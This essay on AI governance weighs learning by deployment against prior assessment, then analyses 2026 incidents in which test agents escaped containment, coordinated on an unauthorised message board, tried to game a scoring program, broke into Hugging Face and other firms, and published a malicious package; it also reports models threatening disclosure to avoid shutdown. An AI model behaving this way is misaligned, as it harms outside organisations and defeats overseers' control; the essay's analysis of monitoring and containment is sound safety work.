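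Doremus also wants a formal analysis of what managers expect to learn, and why it justifies the expense, before anyone adopts adaptive management. Outside experts should review the analysis for large programmes, and managers should revisit it periodically. For an AI release, the analysis would list in advance which harms a pilot could reveal, how likely it was to reveal them, and which ones it would miss. Most announcements of staged releases don't contain anything like this.

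### A model of gradual adoption

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied similar reasoning to whole economies in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that is more productive and improves faster. A disaster occurs if the new technology turns out to have seriously harmful uses, and some of the sectors that adopted it then cannot switch back. As time passes without a disaster, society becomes more confident that none is coming.

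Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that adoption should be slow at first and faster later. Suppose people initially put the chance that the technology is dangerous at 10 per cent, and that if it is dangerous, there is a 50 per cent chance each year that the danger becomes apparent. They should lower their estimate to about 5.3 per cent after one year with no sign of danger, and to about 2.7 per cent after two. With the payoffs in the earlier example, one further period of use would be worthwhile once the estimate fell below about 3.8 per cent, so they should wait two years.

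Faster improvement in AI can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, contrary to the common argument that societies should hurry because it is improving quickly. If the damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster improvement also means faster-growing losses for a sector that can't switch back. Adopting a year earlier brings one extra year of gains, while the possible losses continue for as long as the sector is stuck.

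In the model, companies also adopt too fast when they don't pay for all the damage they cause. A uniform policy across sectors helps but generally isn't enough, because the damage would be greater in some sectors than in others. This reasoning implies stricter rules for AI that runs a power grid than for AI that writes advertisements.

These results depend on strong assumptions, the most important of which is that society learns about the danger as time passes without a disaster, whether or not many people use the technology. If people learn only through use, slow adoption also slows learning. AI probably fits this assumption only in some respects. Laboratories can find out more about a model's ability to help with weapons while the public waits, but nobody learns much about how classrooms adapt to AI if no classroom uses it. The results also depend on society recognising the disaster when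 it happens. If harm accumulated unnoticed, society would mistake the quiet years for evidence of safety.

### What nobody can undo

The forum post treats reversibility as a matter of degree, although people often speak of decisions as simply reversible or irreversible. The degree depends on how far an effect would fade if people stopped causing it and how far they could undo it by trying. This view also means judging the reversibility of each kind of harm separately, since a developer may be able to withdraw a model without being able to reverse what it did.

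| Kind of harm | What people can still undo | What they can't undo | How much harm a small trial could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | The copy on the developer's site, and plans for the next model | Copies that others have downloaded or altered | All of it, if one tester leaks the files |
| Dangerous knowledge | Access to the model that supplied it | What people have learned or saved | All of it, if one person uses the knowledge |
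| Deaths | The fault, for later users | The deaths | Usually a share in proportion to the number of users |
| Dependence | Some of it, slowly and often with distress | Time and opportunities that users have lost | A share in proportion to the number of users |
| Loss of control over a system | Anything that people can still shut down and repair | Possibly everything that follows | All of it, if the system can escape the trial |

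The danger of leaked knowledge varies more than the table suggests. The speedrun trick that leaked from OpenAI was harmless. A flaw in a web browser is more serious, but becomes much less dangerous once the maker has fixed it and most people have updated. No update can protect everyone from a recipe for a new pathogen. A developer could therefore sensibly learn about some hacking risks through a restricted release to defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but shouldn't use a release to find out whether its model gives good advice on making pathogens.

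Death is the clearest irreversible harm, yet societies accept a small risk of it in order to learn. After animal tests, doctors give a new drug to a few hundred patients, knowing it might kill someone. They do this because the trial limits the number of people at risk, the patients have consented, and the results may save many more people. So irreversible harm does not by itself rule out learning by deploying. A small, closely monitored trial is defensible when the harm can't spread beyond its participants.

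OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows how hard dependence can be to reverse. OpenAI rolled back the flattering update quickly, but withdrawing the model itself proved much harder. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some of them describing the loss of a friend, and OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days. It didn't remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT again until February 2026. The company was technically able to remove the model throughout, but its customers' attachment made doing so difficult. A model with more devoted users might have taken longer to withdraw.

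Dependence on a product can also go unnoticed until users lose it. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students, some of whom practised mathematics with an AI tool that could give them the answers. Those students did better in practice, but after losing the tool they scored about 17 per cent lower in examinations than students who had never used AI. A company that watched only its own usage data would have seen students succeeding. Some trials should therefore include a planned period without the product, early enough that the developer can still change it easily.

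Loss of control is the hardest kind of harm to learn about through deployment, because the same failure might prevent people from applying the lesson. OpenAI includes "irrecoverable loss of human thriving" among the possible outcomes. It also wants remote monitoring, secure containment and reliable fail-safes for systems that might copy themselves or change their own goals. Developers need to know that these measures work before they depend on them, so a public release can't be the first test. Simulations can provide some evidence. Anthropic placed models from several companies in fictional workplaces, and some threatened to reveal sensitive information to avoid being replaced or shut down. No real person was at risk, though the results may not predict how the models would behave in real workplaces.

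### Open weights and the advice to monitor

The problem is most acute for published weights. In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of the risks and benefits of openly available models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, published the study in July 2024 as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The agency found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. It advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being, but to collect and evaluate evidence about their risks and be ready to act if the risks grew.

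The agency asked how much risk open weights add beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and textbooks. This is a fair way to judge an existing model, and it takes into account the considerable benefits of openness to researchers and small companies. But monitoring can't protect anyone from a model whose weights are already public. It can only improve the next decision, as with the permits to fill wetlands. So the advice is sound as long as the most dangerous open model is only slightly more dangerous than the one before it and the damage from one mistake is bearable.

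Open models have usually matched the abilities of leading closed models some time later, so officials could get some warning by testing the closed models, and could decide in advance which abilities should not appear in published weights. The NTIA's advice would be much stronger if it included a threshold of this kind. Otherwise, officials would have to agree on one while a company was waiting to publish, and perhaps after a foreign competitor had already done so.

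President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and in his AI Action Plan of July 2025 he told the government to encourage open-source and open-weight models. The plan also gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, a leading role in evaluating frontier systems for national security risks. That September the centre published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose weights are public. When testers used a common method to bypass safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. Officials could warn people about the DeepSeek models, but no American agency could recall copies already downloaded.

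Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They concluded that it still fell short of the company's High threshold. They were following the company's own advice to consider how a malicious person could alter a model. This up-front assessment looked for harm that deployment would have revealed too late. It covered only the alterations that OpenAI thought of and had the resources to try, and fine-tuning methods will improve while the published weights stay available. A developer should therefore publish a model's weights only if the model tests well below its threshold.

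### Matching the response to the harm

The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, proposed a way of sorting these cases in November 2026. Chinese and foreign experts contributed to its report, including staff of companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and Zeng Yi of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the programme. They rate each situation for urgency and for potential consequences. Urgency depends on how much harm is already happening, how fast it spreads and how long people have to intervene. Consequences depend on how far the harm reaches, how long it lasts and whether people can reverse it. The two ratings lead to four kinds of response:

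- If the harm is urgent but each incident is fairly limited, the priority is to contain it quickly. Fraud with cloned voices is an example.
- If the harm could be widespread but builds up slowly, the priority is to monitor it over the long term and adjust early. Effects on education and employment belong here.
- If the harm is urgent, widespread and hard to reverse, the priority is to assess the system before deployment and to prepare ways to intervene afterwards, such as rollback and human takeover.
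- If the harm is less urgent, limited and easy to correct, routine management and periodic review are enough.

Sorting risks into groups is more useful than a general preference for assessing systems before release or learning by deploying them, because one system can need several responses. A company might test a model's knowledge of pathogens before release, monitor its effect on schoolwork for years, and correct its clumsy jokes when users complain. The World Internet Conference also allows a risk to move between groups as abilities and safeguards change. A large expansion of use, entry into a high-impact setting or a cluster of similar incidents should prompt a new assessment.

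The scheme gives no numerical thresholds, however, so it can't settle a dispute between a developer that calls a risk limited and a critic who calls it widespread. It also combines reversibility with reach and duration, although a harm can be severe on one measure and mild on another. A chatbot that persuades one person to stop taking essential medicine does limited but irreversible damage. Under the scheme, the recommended response would probably be to contain such cases quickly, which would protect later patients but not the first. The developer should still run any inexpensive tests that would have prevented the first case.

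The advice on slow harms also deserves more caution. The experts assume that a harm that builds up slowly leaves a long time to intervene, but Collingridge's dilemma suggests that intervening may get harder during that time, as schools redesign their courses around a tool and companies stop hiring the junior staff it replaces. Monitoring is enough only if the developer or the government also preserves alternatives. For example, a school system could keep some examinations and courses that don't rely on AI until it knows how pupils fare without AI.

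### A test for the decision-maker

A developer or regulator that wants to learn from a release could put these questions to the system first, taking each serious harm separately:

1. If the harm began, could somebody stop it by withdrawing the system, and could anyone repair the damage already done?
2. Would the harm from a trial stay roughly in proportion to the size of the trial?
3. What can testers find out without exposing the public?
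4. How likely is the trial to reveal the harm before the next stage, and is that likely enough?
5. What irrecoverable losses would delay cause, and what would people learn during it?

When harm can be stopped and repaired, the developer should normally release in stages, monitor closely and set triggers for action. Anyone asking for a long study first would have to show what it would add. When harm can't be repaired but its extent would depend on the size of the trial, the developer should do as medicine does: complete the laboratory work, then start small and seek consent. When one small release could do unlimited damage, the developer should not use deployment to learn about that harm. It should make a safety case from tests that don't expose the public, or keep the system contained.

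American law already contains a rule like the last one. Glicksman and Page cite a provision of the National Forest Management Act that allows timber sales only where logging will not "irreversibly" damage the soil, slopes or watershed, whereas NEPA requires agencies only to describe irreversible commitments of resources. Like the forest provision, an AI rule could prohibit certain releases based on a short list of harms and leave other harms to monitoring.

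The fourth question has a rough numerical answer. Let p be the chance that the system is harmful, B the benefit of wide release if it is harmless, and H the size of the harm if it isn't. A clean trial justifies wide release only if the trial would have detected the harm with a probability greater than 1 − (1 − p)B/(pH). With the earlier figures, this threshold is 64 per cent. Since a developer that wants to release can choose a low p and a low H, outside experts should set or at least review both, and publish the range they consider plausible. If release is justified for some values in that range but not others, the decision-maker should narrow the range before doing anything irreversible.

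The test permits a staged release of an update like the flattering GPT-4o after a short check for flattery, because the developer can restore the old version. A chatbot that remembers its users and acts like a friend calls for a long trial with volunteers, including a period without the chatbot. A model that might help someone make a pathogen fails the first two questions once its weights are public. Its developer should therefore study it thoroughly, and deliberately try to make it dangerous and study the result, before deciding whether to publish the weights.

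A model that is very good at finding software flaws is the hardest case. Criminals could use it to do irreparable damage, but withholding it also leaves defenders worse off each week, particularly if a rival is about to release a similar model. The test favours giving it first to a few defenders on the developer's own servers and keeping the weights secret. The developer should widen access only when it can show that its monitoring would catch attackers often enough, and when the most important flaws the model found have been fixed.

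## Harm that occurs before any public release

A developer has to test how well a model hacks before giving it to a few trusted defenders. In 2026, such tests at OpenAI and Anthropic led to break-ins at companies that had no part in them. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage, whereas both sides of the debate about assessment usually focus on what a developer should do at release.

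### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, on several models to learn what they could do and what safeguards they would need. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents, copies of a model that each work through a task alone, were supposed to stay apart and off the internet, but they made contact with one another, reached the internet and searched other companies' systems for the answers to the exercises. An internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible.

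The agents ran commands on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and took full control of one. They obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol copied private test data into a public dataset.

OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Redwood's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board. METR counted about 700 that took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The agents had found a way to cheat on the exercises within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept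 the cheat, although OpenAI's version did not contain the check they were guarding against.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a message for other agents |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet; at about this time an internal team notices such access and the messages |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity brings down an internal service, and security staff open an incident |
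| 8 July | With the service rebuilt and testing under way again, agents regain contact and internet access |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alarm about agents in OpenAI's own systems |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects the two events and announces its involvement |

OpenAI therefore had a warning more than six weeks before the break-in. The team that noticed the agents in late May did not make their significance clear to the people who handled the July outage, who then allowed testing to resume. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or did not act on several signs. Hugging Face went public before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that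 OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

The design of the test also contributed. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI could have used its records before July to identify exercises that might be impossible, and it could have given the agents an acceptable way to stop.

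### Three organisations and Anthropic's models

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through 141,006 test runs, which found six where a model had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

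Three models were involved, and they behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs its reasoning eventually identified the target as real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which stayed public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further in.
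- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once its reasoning identified the target as real.

Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that the newest model stopped, but warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so someone who read 1,000 runs at random would have had only a 4 per cent chance of finding any of the six. Anthropic found them because it learned from OpenAI's announcement what to look for in records it had held since the spring. This is a point in favour of learning from failure, as long as companies publish their failures.

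### The incident of 20 September

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run reached the internet and queried a public chatbot, and OpenAI stopped the run. The incident was minor compared with the July attack, but it came after two months of work on containment.

Robinson, who resigned soon afterwards, claims that about two and a half hours passed between the alarm and the shutdown. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* gives OpenAI's account of a September incident that is almost certainly the same one. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the model within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The account doesn't include the time of the shutdown, so the quick review is compatible with Robinson's claim but doesn't confirm it.

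OpenAI had already set a stricter standard. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported in August that staff were expected to pause the activity behind a serious alert unless they could confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If Robinson is right and the rule applied to this run, OpenAI let it continue for about two hours too long. OpenAI could settle this by publishing when the run stopped.

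### What the companies paused

OpenAI locked away the research model behind the July attack. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned run. That run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. After the September incident, the company suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models.

The August pause was a response to the break-in and also, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), to early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI said it wanted more evidence of alignment before restarting its largest run, but this is a general aim, and an outsider could not have checked whether the company had met it.

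Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on the day it began its review. It also temporarily halted training, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary. It later delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic says it made that decision independently of any security incident.

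These pauses cost money, as does the closer monitoring that followed. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. Both companies corrected course despite the expense, but only after their models had broken into other people's systems.

### A safety case for a training run

On 28 September OpenAI published guidelines for the documentation it wants developers to produce before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI hopes this documentation will grow into full safety cases. Arguing that a training run is safe is harder than arguing that a deployment is safe because the model changes during the run, so nobody can test the final model in advance.

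The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out the three things OpenAI thinks a developer should show:

- Training discourages misbehaviour. The developer removes faulty exercises that reward cheating, and blocks the run if the model recognises too often that it is in a test.
- Containment holds. Staff attack their own isolated systems, using partly trained versions of the model, and repair what they find.
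- Monitoring works in time. It detects misbehaviour as it happens, alerts somebody on call and can pause the run automatically.

Suppose a model seriously tries to leave its test environment in one run out of 50, containment fails against one attempt in 20, and monitoring misses one escape in 10. If these failures are independent, one run in 10,000 ends in an undetected escape. In July OpenAI had not switched on its monitoring of the models' reasoning for the ExploitGym tests, and without any monitoring the figure would be one in 1,000. The failures are probably not independent, since a model good enough to escape may also be good at avoiding notice. If monitoring missed half of escapes, the figure would be one in 2,000. A developer would have to defend each of these numbers, and nobody currently has reliable figures for any of them.

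卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI reviews the case for a training run. A colleague must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team must answer it. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If somebody later discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, OpenAI pauses every run that depends on it.

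These rules bring OpenAI closer to prior assessment because they change how it acts when the risk is uncertain. Under its 2025 statement, the company would release a model unless the risk looked unacceptable. Under the new guidelines, a training run cannot start or continue until its team has made a case for it that survives the dissent and the vetoes. The team also makes that case earlier, before a finished product and a launch date add to the pressure to go ahead. The approach still allows learning, since the team revises its case as the run produces evidence, and an automatic pause meets the full definition of a trigger. It resembles a well-enforced adaptive plan more than a single impact statement.

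OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that AI developers will struggle to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. Auditors are to have enough access to check the safety cases, but the guidelines call for OpenAI to publish only what it learns from investigating serious incidents. An impact statement, by contrast, is public before the decision. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that the plan would be enough but thinks that carrying it out in full would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of its current practice.

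By November, OpenAI had extended the idea to later stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before it reaches customers. It also commits the company to training frontier models without live internet access.

### Who paid for the lesson

Events in 2026 offer some support for limited use under close monitoring. OpenAI's staff caught the long-running model's failures while only a few of them had access to it. The company detected the September incident within minutes, whereas in July the first effective alarm came eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face. The safeguards on released products also seem to work. OpenAI later found that its normal ChatGPT set-up could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same exercises, and Anthropic says its product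 safeguards would have blocked what its models did.

OpenAI also replayed the July activity with its expanded monitoring. The alarm went off about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But the company had used its knowledge of the attack to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour. The replay is good evidence that OpenAI would catch the same attack again, and much weaker evidence that it would catch a different one.

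The July tests were limited, but OpenAI was not watching them closely. It already monitored the reasoning of models in many training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but had not extended this monitoring to these tests. Anthropic says that checking the internet connections beforehand and watching the tests live would have helped reveal its problem sooner. Neither company had to break into anybody's systems to learn these things, so both cases fail van de Poel's condition that an experiment on society must be the only reasonable way to gain the knowledge.

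The people harmed had not agreed to it. Hugging Face had to investigate and repair its systems, and a model the security company had never dealt with obtained its credentials. At least two organisations did not know about the break-ins until Anthropic contacted them, so until then they could not change their passwords or warn their customers. The developers also lost time and money, but they got safer models in return.

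The objection that outsiders bore the harm fits the spring and summer break-ins much better than the favourable reading does. The favourable reading fits the September incident better, because the monitoring was running and the consequences were small. But OpenAI probably would not have had that monitoring without the July attack.

Outside reviewers may see less of a pre-release incident than the developers do. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7–13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and the agents' later entry into OpenAI's own systems. METR also found that 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, which supports OpenAI's new guideline that companies keep tamper-proof records. METR now wants independent investigations into the causes of such incidents, and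 accepts that a full one could take weeks or months (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". If that is right, the case for learning from such failures is weakening, because it depends on people being able to repair the next one.

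### Where a review would have to begin

A review that began at release could not have prevented any of this harm. It would never have examined the research model, and Anthropic's incidents and the September escape happened during testing and training. Such a review would still help judge the version that customers receive, with its safeguards on.

Starting the review at internal deployment would probably not have been enough either. OpenAI distinguishes research, where it trains and tests models, from internal deployment, where staff use them for practical work, and its agents caused the damage during research. OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* covers externally deployed models, and internal models only in some cases. A law that copied this boundary would not cover a model still being tested.

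Prior assessment also carries risks. The July break-in happened during an assessment in which testers had removed the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. A regulator that required more hacking tests before release, without setting rules for those tests, would have created more opportunities for the same accident.

The capability thresholds that Altman and Brockman proposed in November would trigger the review whether or not the developer plans a release. InfoCom reports that OpenAI would measure capability with several tests, mainly perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. This gap is serious because reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour without improving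 its predictions of text, and OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised communication increased during such training. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's published scores, and the proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

A simpler starting point would be the first time a developer lets a model with strong hacking skills run code, in training or in a test. Before that, the developer would have to show that somebody independent had checked the model's isolation, that monitoring was running, that a named person could stop the work, and that the developer was ready to warn anyone affected. The developer could prepare this evidence in days, and a competent security engineer could check most of it without knowing anything about the model.
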